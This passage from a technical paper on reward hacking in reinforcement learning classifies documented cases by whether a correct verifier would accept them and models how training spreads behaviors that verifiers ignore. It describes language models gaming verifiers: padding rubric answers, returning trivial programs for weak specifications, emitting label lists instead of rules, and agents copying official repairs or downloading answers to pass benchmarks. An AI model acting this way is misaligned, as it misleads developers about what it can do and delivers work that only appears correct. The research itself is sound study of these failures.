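An earlier formalism comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It has a true reward Ṙ(s) for each state s of the world and a corruption function C_s, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The theory seems to be about verifier error, and it describes such errors well. The WorkArena script that lost its warning flag when the page reloaded was a corrupted channel in this sense.

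But the formalism is more general than its name suggests, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, one could start from any true reward and any observed reward and let C be the difference between them. Suppose the true reward is the average of correctness and safety. A function that sorts and copies then has a true reward of 0.5 and an observed reward of 1, so its reward is corrupted even though the verifier worked perfectly. If the true reward is correctness alone, the exact verifier's reward is not corrupted.

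They also prove that observed rewards alone cannot identify the true reward. For every true reward Ṙ, there is an opposite reward, 1 − Ṙ, and a corruption function that together produce exactly the same observations. Because a policy that does well under one reward does badly under the other, every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could suffer, unless we assume something about how the reward can go wrong. The same problem arises when classifying a response from its reward alone. A reward of 1 is equally consistent with a sound program, a false acceptance and a copier, so telling them apart requires a separate judgment about what the developer wanted.

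The definitions classify the two cases as follows.

| Definition | Hard-coded program that the verifier wrongly accepts | Sorting function that copies data and that the verifier rightly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking | Negative side effect |
| Leike and colleagues | Specification problem, tested as reward gaming | Specification problem, tested as a side effect |
| Skalse and colleagues, true return includes safety | Can make the pair hackable | Can make the pair hackable |
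| Moya and colleagues, true return is correctness | Hack | Correct response |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, true reward includes safety | Hacking if the policy ends up worse than the base policy | Hacking if the policy ends up worse than the base policy |
| Everitt and colleagues | Corrupted reward | Corrupted only if the true reward includes safety |

### The dispute over the term

In the broad usage, reward hacking is any gain in reward that comes with a loss against the developer's intent. This usage has a long history under several names. DeepMind (2020), in a post on "specification gaming", counted both the reward and the choice of training environment as part of a task's specification. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behavior and wrote of models hacking either an underspecified reward or an "unarticulated constraint". An unarticulated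 constraint is more or less what U stands for. The name can vary even within one paper. For example, the conference version of Skalse and colleagues' work is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but its abstract defines "reward hacking".

The best argument for the broad usage is that developers and users care about the whole result. If a program leaks someone's data, it doesn't help that person to learn that the verifier was right. The broad usage also keeps a developer from declaring success too early. Arunkumar and colleagues list their decision-only verifier among seven "degraded" ones, although it judges every decision correctly. Counting ties as half, it would choose the explanation with worse reasons 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

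This definition covers too much. It counts a model as reward hacking if the model uses the word "genuinely" more often than its developers intended because a reward model happened to favor it. That example comes from *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post about a different ambiguity. People also say "reward hacking" when a deployed model cheats on a task, for instance by overwriting a user's tests, even though no training reward is at stake. The post calls this "task gaming" and points out that it can arise even when the training reward was sound. It proposes reserving "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified training reward, which still includes more than verifier error.

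In the narrow usage, which Moya and colleagues adopt, "reward hacking" refers only to verifier error. This gives developers something they can look for and repair, and the repair is finished when the verifier is correct. Ray describes defects in a verifier's implementation as an especially concrete class of loophole, and can search for them before training any model. But "no reward hacking" then means only that S holds, and a reader who knows the broad usage will take it to mean much more.

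Neither usage clearly covers cases where the stated property is itself too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with tools for proving that a program meets its formal specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications without implementing the intended solutions. Tan calls this "specification hacking", and elsewhere in the thesis reward hacking. The checker was right about each specification, so this would not be reward hacking on a strict reading of the narrow usage. Yet these programs differ from the copiers because they earned their reward through the loophole. They belong in the same category as the robot that makes its own messes. Tan addressed the problem by filtering out the vulnerable tasks rather than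 changing the checker.

When counting cases, keeping the mechanisms separate matters more than the choice of word. The rubric study did this by separating the judge's errors from the rubric's limits. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark assembled from eleven public datasets, uses one label for padding a recommendation letter with superlatives, hard-coding expected outputs, rewriting the grading function, and sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, also uses the term broadly, including for neglect of unmeasured quality, but it warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate. It asks researchers to report the rule they used to identify exploits and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

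## On which side of the line do documented cases fall?

We can classify a documented case by asking whether a correct verifier for the stated property S would still accept the response. If not, the original verdict was a false acceptance, and if so, whatever is wrong lies outside S. The removal check used on the sorting functions can then show whether the reward depended on the behavior.

S should come from something people wrote before they saw the response, such as the task's instructions, a rubric or a benchmark's documentation. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes a response can always claim that S ruled it out. In real cases, unlike the sorting functions, researchers rarely have a correct verifier, so they use a stronger one in its place. Two documents about the same task also sometimes imply different versions of S.

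### Right verdicts on useless answers

The simplest cases come from verifiable instruction following, where a prompt combines a request with a constraint that a program can check. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. It replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." Three language-model judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request. Without the constraint, the model's reply to the same request scored 9.33.

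The program that checks the constraint has to count numbers, and the reply contains five. If S is "the response meets the constraint", a correct verifier would also accept the reply. The prompt did ask for a real answer, but the verifier wasn't designed to check for one, so that requirement was unstated as far as the reward was concerned.

Training on this reward made the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations and tested them on the IFBench benchmark. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five configurations. On prompts where the original model had broken the constraint and the trained model met it, the average drop was larger, at 2.05 points.

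Yoon and colleagues call this reward hacking, using the term broadly. The result of the removal check is less clear. A full answer with exactly five numbers would earn the same reward as the empty one, so the reward doesn't strictly depend on ignoring the request. But getting the count right is presumably easier when the model writes almost nothing else, which would give the short reply an indirect advantage.

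### Judge errors and missing criteria

Rubric-based training can go wrong in both ways at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in other runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but had no influence on training.

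If S is "the response meets the written criteria", the panel stands in for a correct verifier. The researchers counted a credit as wrong when the training judge had newly granted it and all three panel members rejected it. They found 53,447 such cases across four runs. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. All of these are false acceptances by the panel's judgment. Even with the strong judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly granted medical credits.

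To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers asked the panel to compare the model before and after training with the strong judge, on 500 medical prompts. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric, but the original model won on 78.4% when the panel judged without it. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those (70%) the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

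The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

One possible reason is that the rubrics mainly reward responses for including things. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of something bad carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.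 Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share met rose most for safety-disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe.

Most of this lies outside S, because a perfect reading of the rubric would still favor the longer answers. Factual errors are a mixed case because some criteria forbade them, but criteria that required checking a response's correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight. A correct verifier could detect a false statement, subtract a little, and still give the response a higher total for its extra content. With a weighted reward, one has to apply the test to each criterion separately, and a requirement can be part of S yet have little effect on training.

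Using a stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. Overall quality on the medical prompts fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining decline includes the effects of the strong judge's own errors as well as the rubric's gaps, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two causes. The researchers also trained only once per setting, and their evidence linking presence criteria to longer answers is correlational.

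### Correct proofs of weak specifications

In Tan's experiments with the language Dafny, S was already written formally. Each task paired a formal specification with an English description. Tan's reward code ran Dafny's proof check and also guarded against cheating by giving no reward to a program that changed the specification or used a command that turns verification off. The problems Tan found were in specifications the model had not changed.

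In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model wrote a program that returned 0 for every input. A verifier that correctly checks whether programs meet the specification has to accept this one, so Tan describes the reward as correct relative to the specification.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, a·b − a − b + 1. The model's program called the helper. Tan groups this with the cowbell program, but the test separates them. The farm program returns the right area for every valid input, so it would pass even if S were "solves the problem described in English". It would satisfy someone who only needed the area, but Tan objected because the training was meant to teach the model to work out algorithms, and this task gave it no reason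 to.

The figures of 2.2% and 58.1% are average rewards on 265 held-out tasks, not the share of programs that Dafny verified. A program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. If every failed program had earned that much, an average of 58.1% would require about 53% of programs to pass, so the share that passed is between about 53% and 58%. It is unclear how much of the increase came from weak specifications, because Tan examined the logged responses to only five of the held-out prompts.

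Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and for whether it gave away the solution. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. The new tasks were also harder and required a different output format, so the drop from 58.1% does not measure the effect of weak specifications.

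### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Test suites provide clear examples of verifier error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of programming exercises. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per task, to set the reward, and the other half used about 105 newer tests per task from MBPP+. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and ran each version five times, for 400 steps.

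Of the programs rewarded under the original tests, 2,821 failed the newer ones. Zhang checked each of them under written rules and confirmed that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. In the other cases, the newer tests rejected good code, used inputs that the task ruled out, required a convention the task never specified, or ran out of time or memory. An earlier version of the rules put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, and the share fell as Zhang identified more of these faults. Failing the newer suite is therefore not enough to make a program a false acceptance, because that depends on whether the program has S, and a stricter suite can get that wrong too.

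The wrong programs appear to be real attempts to solve the problems. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating a single trick. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests barely changed during training (14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last). This still counts as verifier exploitation, but nothing suggests that the model learned to target the verifier's false acceptances.

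It also did little measurable harm. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the newer tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Rewarded errors showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models. Results could differ with larger models or longer training.

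### Cheating that produces correct work

Deliberate cheating often involves no verifier error. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language-model judges to audit 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a benchmark task. They call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect the ability the task is meant to measure. They call an unearned pass a violation if there is also evidence of a concrete mechanism, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and evidence that it affected the grade or was meant to. They found 196 violations and 117 other unearned passes, counting each task once per model.

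In another unearned pass, an agent had to write seven tests for a piece of software. It wrote them all, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. A correct verifier for that rubric would have rejected the response, so this was a false acceptance. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to fool anyone.

In the most common violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, the agent found the official repair in the project's history and copied it. The copied repair works, so if S is "the issue is fixed", a correct verifier would also accept it, and the verifier made no mistake. The agent still cheated deliberately, because it broke an unstated requirement about how it was supposed to arrive at the repair. Copying from project histories accounts for most of the violations by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6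 Sol in the audit.

On this benchmark, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations in 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 11% for the later Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Access to project histories and the internet differed between runs, so these figures do not measure the models' inclinations alone.

Blocking the behavior can greatly reduce how often agents pass in such cases. In a task from another benchmark, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models passed by downloading the original. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. Unlike the sorting functions that copied data, these agents mostly needed the forbidden step to pass, although the file they submitted was correct.

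Intent is also harder to establish than whether a response has S. Two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate, and on 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The automated judges matched them on all 31.

### A list of labels instead of a rule

The cases in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) could fall on either side of the line, depending on how one reads the task. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead answered, in effect, "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". Others disguised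 the list as a rule by naming individual cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". The verifier accepted both kinds of answer because it checked only whether every train got the right label.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues use isomorphic perturbation testing, which amounts to renaming things. They take the model's answer and apply it to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same color, length and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works. A list of names fails, because the names no longer refer to anything. In symbols, let T be the puzzle, Φ(T) its renamed copy and H the model's answer. H is a shortcut if

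V(T, H) = 1 and V(Φ(T), H) = 0.

The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at four difficulty levels. On the 250 hardest, the small model GPT-5 nano gave 184 shortcuts and found a real rule for only 3%. The larger GPT-5 gave 4 shortcuts on the whole benchmark. GPT-5 mini gave 0, then 32, then 84 as the researchers let it reason more. Models without RLVR gave none, and Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. But the comparison has weaknesses. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also gave no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, gave 13.

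A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one for answers that worked on the original puzzle and the other for answers that worked on the renamed copy. They scored both models both ways. For the model rewarded on the original puzzles, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the original puzzles than on the renamed copies, out of a maximum of 10. For the other model, the difference stayed near zero.

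The prompt asks for a minimal rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". If S is that requirement, a list of names doesn't meet it and the verifier was wrong to accept one. Helff and colleagues take this view. But the puzzles come from inductive logic programming, where the standard definition of success is that the answer implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. A list of names meets that definition. If S is "labels the examples correctly", the verifier made no error, because it was never required to check for generality.

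Renaming is also not a correct verifier of whether an answer states a general rule, because an answer that listed each eastbound train by its exact combination of colors and loads would still pass.

### Does the distinction depend on how one words S?

Rewording S can move the train puzzles, and most of the other cases, across the line. One could therefore object that the line may reflect the observer's choice of words and nothing about the model.

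| Case | The acceptance was right if S is | The acceptance was wrong if S is | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers and no answer | Meets the constraint | Answers the request and meets the constraint | Added a second term to the reward |
| Long, less accurate medical answer | Meets the written criteria | Is a good answer | Used a better judge |
| Dafny program that returns 0 | Meets the formal specification | Solves the problem in the description | Dropped tasks with weak specifications |
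| Copied software repair | Fixes the issue | Fixes the issue without looking up the answer | Removed the answer from the environment |
| List of train labels | Labels the examples correctly | States a general rule | Tested the answer on a renamed puzzle |

The usual reply is that developers can still use a fixed S to determine what to repair. One can check this against what happened when researchers tried a repair.

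The distinction works well when S is written down separately from the program or judge that checks it. The better medical judge reduced the decline in quality, but the rubric still favored longer answers, and fixing the cowbell problem required a different task, not a better proof checker. Counting numbers more carefully would not have helped Yoon and colleagues. They left the verifier unchanged and measured how probable each response would be under the original model if the prompt contained only the request. A response earned a bonus if this probability fell between those of two reference answers from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without. Responses above that range earned no bonus, because repetitive text can also be highly probable. Average quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started, while constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64, a smaller gain than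 with the verifier alone.

The copied repairs show that something other than the verifier or S may need to change. Luo and colleagues removed the official repair from the project history, noting that editing the prompt or the grader would not have solved the problem. In a related case, their first fix closed one route but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and it was read in one of seven new attempts.

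The reply is less helpful for the train puzzles. A developer who believes S is "states a general rule" would fix the verifier by adding the renaming test. A developer who believes S is "labels the examples correctly" would keep the old check and add the renaming test as a new requirement. Both would end up with the same program. When the verifier's code is the only precise statement of S, classifying the case shows who made the mistake but doesn't help decide what to do next.

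Still, some verifier errors are errors under more than one definition of S, which limits where the line can be drawn. Besides their decision-only verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues tested one that used an outdated set of access rules with one rule missing. In the worst case, it got 10.11% of all 124,416 possible decisions wrong. These are errors whether S is "the right decision" or "the right decision for the right reasons". Likewise, the 1,342 wrong programs in Zhang's audit are false acceptances under any definition of S that requires a program to do what the task describes.

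More data from training would not settle the disputed cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer false acceptances while preserving correct responses. Their remedy uses outside labels of correctness for some responses, and someone must decide what "correct" means before assigning them. A count of reward hacks also depends on that decision, so it means little without a statement of S. GPT-5 nano's answers to the 1,000 train puzzles include 368 false acceptances if S requires a general rule, and none if S requires only the right labels.

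## What does training do to behavior the verifier ignores?

Training can make a behavior much more or less common even when the verifier ignores it. A behavior that is more common among right answers than among wrong ones will spread along with the right answers. Its frequency can also change because of how the algorithm updates the model, or because the behavior competes with the rewarded property for something scarce, such as space in the response. The simplest case can be solved exactly.

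### Accepted responses keep their starting odds

Take a single prompt, write π0 for the policy before training, and let R(y) be the reward for response y. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), with y drawn from π.

To find the best policy, multiply each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π0(y) + β log Z. If we substitute this for R(y) in the objective, the π0 terms cancel and leave

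β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard result.

Now compare two responses. Z cancels, and their odds at the optimum are

π*(y1) / π*(y2) = [π0(y1) / π0(y2)] · exp((R(y1) − R(y2))/β).

If the verifier accepts both responses, their rewards are equal and the exponential is 1, so training leaves their relative odds unchanged, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. Training changes only the odds of accepted responses against rejected ones, which it multiplies by exp(1/β).

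Preserved odds can still be very uneven. If one right answer was a thousand times as likely as another before training, it still is afterward. This fits what GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum itself tends to concentrate its probability.

### Copying can triple without a false acceptance

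In the sorting task with the exact verifier, 30% of the functions that sorted also copied the user's data, compared with 5% of those that failed. That made 100 copiers in 1,000 responses, or 10%. At the optimum, these two percentages stay the same, because all responses within each group keep their relative odds. If the verifier accepts a share a of responses, the overall rate of copying is therefore

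0.30a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.25a.

| Penalty strength β | Share accepted | Copying among accepted functions | Copying overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 0.28 | 90% | 30% | 27.5% |
| 0.17 | 99% | 30% | 29.75% |

As acceptance nears 100%, copying nears 30%, three times its starting rate, even though the verifier makes no mistakes. Cai and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At the exact optimum, this would multiply the odds of acceptance by e^1000, so almost all responses would be accepted.

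Training thus moves the overall rate of a behavior toward the rate it already had among accepted responses. If copying had been equally common in both groups, its frequency would not have changed. If it had been more common among the failures, training would have reduced it, again without the verifier checking for it. (An attacker who can influence the starting model could create such a correlation on purpose.)

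This calculation assumes one prompt, a policy flexible enough to represent π*, and training that reaches the exact optimum. With several prompts, the overall share of copiers among accepted responses can change even if the share on each prompt does not. For example, the verifier might accept 90% of responses on an easy prompt and 10% on a hard one, with copiers making up a tenth of the accepted responses on the easy prompt and half on the hard one. If both prompts come up equally often, copiers make up 14% of all accepted responses. Once the policy solves both prompts every time, they make up 30%, because the hard prompt now contributes as many accepted responses as the easy one.

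Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and many runs have no KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model, because training starts from π0 and usually ends before the policy has moved far from it.

### Training without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model, even without a penalty for diverging.

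One way to get a distribution that earns full reward is to sample responses from the original policy, discard every one the verifier rejects, and keep the rest in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that earn full reward, this filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original policy. They also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully rewarded policy that the model can represent. The convergence result assumes that the representable policies form a convex set, which may not hold for a neural network.

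In the sorting task, the filtered policy always sorts and copies 30% of the time. Its divergence from the starting policy is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. A policy that always sorts and never copies also excludes the 60 outputs that copy, so its divergence is at least −log 0.14, or about 1.97. If training finds the always-sorting policy closest to the starting policy, that policy will still copy 30% of the time.

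Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and they trained dozens of models with different settings. As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The fine-tuned models that reached similar scores on the new task lost more of their older skills.

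They also ran a small test in which an image classifier had to distinguish even handwritten digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The classifier's divergence from the starting model on this task predicted how much it forgot about classifying images of clothing, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The R² in the language-model experiments was 0.71. When they fine-tuned the classifier on the set of correct labels closest to its original behavior, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the divergence than on the training algorithm.

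This seems to happen because the model learns from its own samples. A simplified algorithm that learned only from the model's accepted responses behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used negative examples from another model behaved like fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, removing the KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, but it did make a difference for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

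This evidence bears only indirectly on the sorting example, because both groups measured skills on other tasks. Neither measured whether different right answers to the same prompt kept their relative probabilities. A small divergence from the starting model doesn't settle that question either, because the perfect sorter that copies 30% of the time and the one that never copies differ in divergence by only about 0.36.

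### Drift toward the more common answer

A different analysis of training without a penalty predicts that the odds will change. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) treat the policy as a choice among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable score, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training moves the scores along the gradient of the average reward. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

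d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, here the reward minus the current average reward. Two accepted outcomes have the same positive advantage until acceptance is complete, so whichever is more probable gains on the other.

The sorting functions have three outcomes: 14% sort without copying, 6% sort and copy, and 80% fail. Both accepted outcomes have an advantage of 0.8, so the log-odds of copying versus sorting without copying change at the rate 0.8 × (0.06 − 0.14) = −0.064, and copying's share of accepted functions falls. If we follow the equation until the verifier accepts 90% of responses, that share drops from 30% to about 11%. If copying had started at 70% of accepted functions, it would have risen to about 89%.

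The prediction depends heavily on what counts as one outcome. If each of the 200 sorting functions is a separate outcome with the same probability of 0.001, the odds between copying and clean sorting don't change. A language model is presumably somewhere in between, because similar functions depend on many of the same parameters.

This drift appears to contradict the convergence theorem in *RL's Razor*, probably because the two analyses model an update differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a move to the closest reweighted distribution, whereas Sinha and colleagues follow the plain gradient, which scales each outcome's update by its probability. A KL penalty counteracts the drift. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept probability on both regions at every penalty strength above zero.

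Some training methods change the relative odds of correct answers even at their optimum. In the self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, a copy of the model sees a correct response and, as the teacher, judges the model's own attempts token by token. Common correct answers are more likely to become the teacher's example, and the teacher then favors responses that resemble it. In the same simulation, this method concentrated on one of the two regions however strong the penalty was.

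Experiments with language models have found real drift. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark whose verifier reports whether an answer is right and also which of the possible right answers it is. The tasks include coloring graphs and writing Python code. To measure variety separately from accuracy, they used the probability that two correct responses give different solutions:

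1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. Variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, covering three algorithms and five kinds of task. In the Python tasks, the model at first solved 73 of 128 new problems in more than one way. After one form of training, the number was as low as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to the way training proceeds, since a pass-or-fail reward has no preference among right answers. As a solution becomes rare, it seldom appears in the model's samples, so training seldom reinforces it. Their remedy stores one example of every right solution the model has found and rehearses them all equally often. It improved both accuracy and variety in their tests. As a remedy for harmful behavior it could backfire, though. If it counted copying and clean sorting as two kinds of solution, the rehearsal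 would push both toward half of the accepted functions.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that GRPO and two similar algorithms end up putting most of the probability on a prompt on a single strategy, under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of responses. They also prove that a KL penalty of fixed strength β cannot always prevent this. This second result applies only when the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by a large enough margin relative to β, so it is compatible with training preserving the odds between strategies that get the same reward.

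Small early differences can decide which solution training reaches, so two runs can reach the same accuracy but behave differently. This is a case of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of models, in some cases changing only the random seed, that did equally well on held-out test data but behaved differently under conditions closer to real use. For example, eye disease classifiers that matched on ordinary test images varied in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, so developers could not use the ordinary tests to choose between them.

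### The hacked-share equation with new labels

The drift equation treats outcomes as if each had its own score, but in a neural network, an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. Moya and colleagues derived an equation that allows for this, in order to explain how wrong answers spread among the answers a faulty verifier accepts.

Let G be the correct responses, H the hacks and N the rejected responses. As before, p is the probability of acceptance and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. The log-odds of a hack among accepted responses, z = log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

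dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and with the gradients held fixed, it grows with the share of hacks. That share rises whenever the sum of the two terms is positive.

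The derivation assumes only that the verifier accepts everything in G and H and rejects everything in N, so the responses in H don't have to be wrong. If G contains clean sorting functions and H contains copying ones, the equation describes how copying spreads under a correct verifier. This is an inference from the derivation, since Moya and colleagues apply the equation only to verifier errors.

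With three independent scores, as in the drift model, the leakage term is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2. Since 30% of accepted functions copy, the second term is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the sum is −0.4. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 gives −0.064, the same rate as before. In this simple model, copying spreads among accepted functions only if more than half of them already copy.

Shared parameters can change that. Perhaps working functions tend to be longer and more elaborate than failing ones, and functions that write files even more so. An update that favors working functions would then also favor file writing. Leakage would be positive, and copying could spread from a small minority. In other cases, leakage could be strongly negative and copying could die out. It would be impossible to tell from the reward which was happening, because the verifier accepts both groups.

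Huang and colleagues compared the gradients of correct solutions to mathematics problems and found some evidence that updates spread between similar responses. Solutions that used the same method tended to reinforce each other, while those that used different methods had weak or negative effects on each other. No one appears to have measured the two terms for a harmful behavior under a correct verifier, so the equation is more useful for explaining possible outcomes than for predicting which will occur.

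### Competition for scarce resources

A sorting function can copy a list without losing any reward. Meeting other unstated requirements does reduce reward, because it uses time, money or space that could have gone toward the rewarded property. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this tradeoff. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility, U(s), increases with every attribute of the state s. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so once the robot has used all the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

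In their first theorem, a robot keeps improving its objective until the world settles into a final state, where every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. That would improve the objective, so the state would not have been final.

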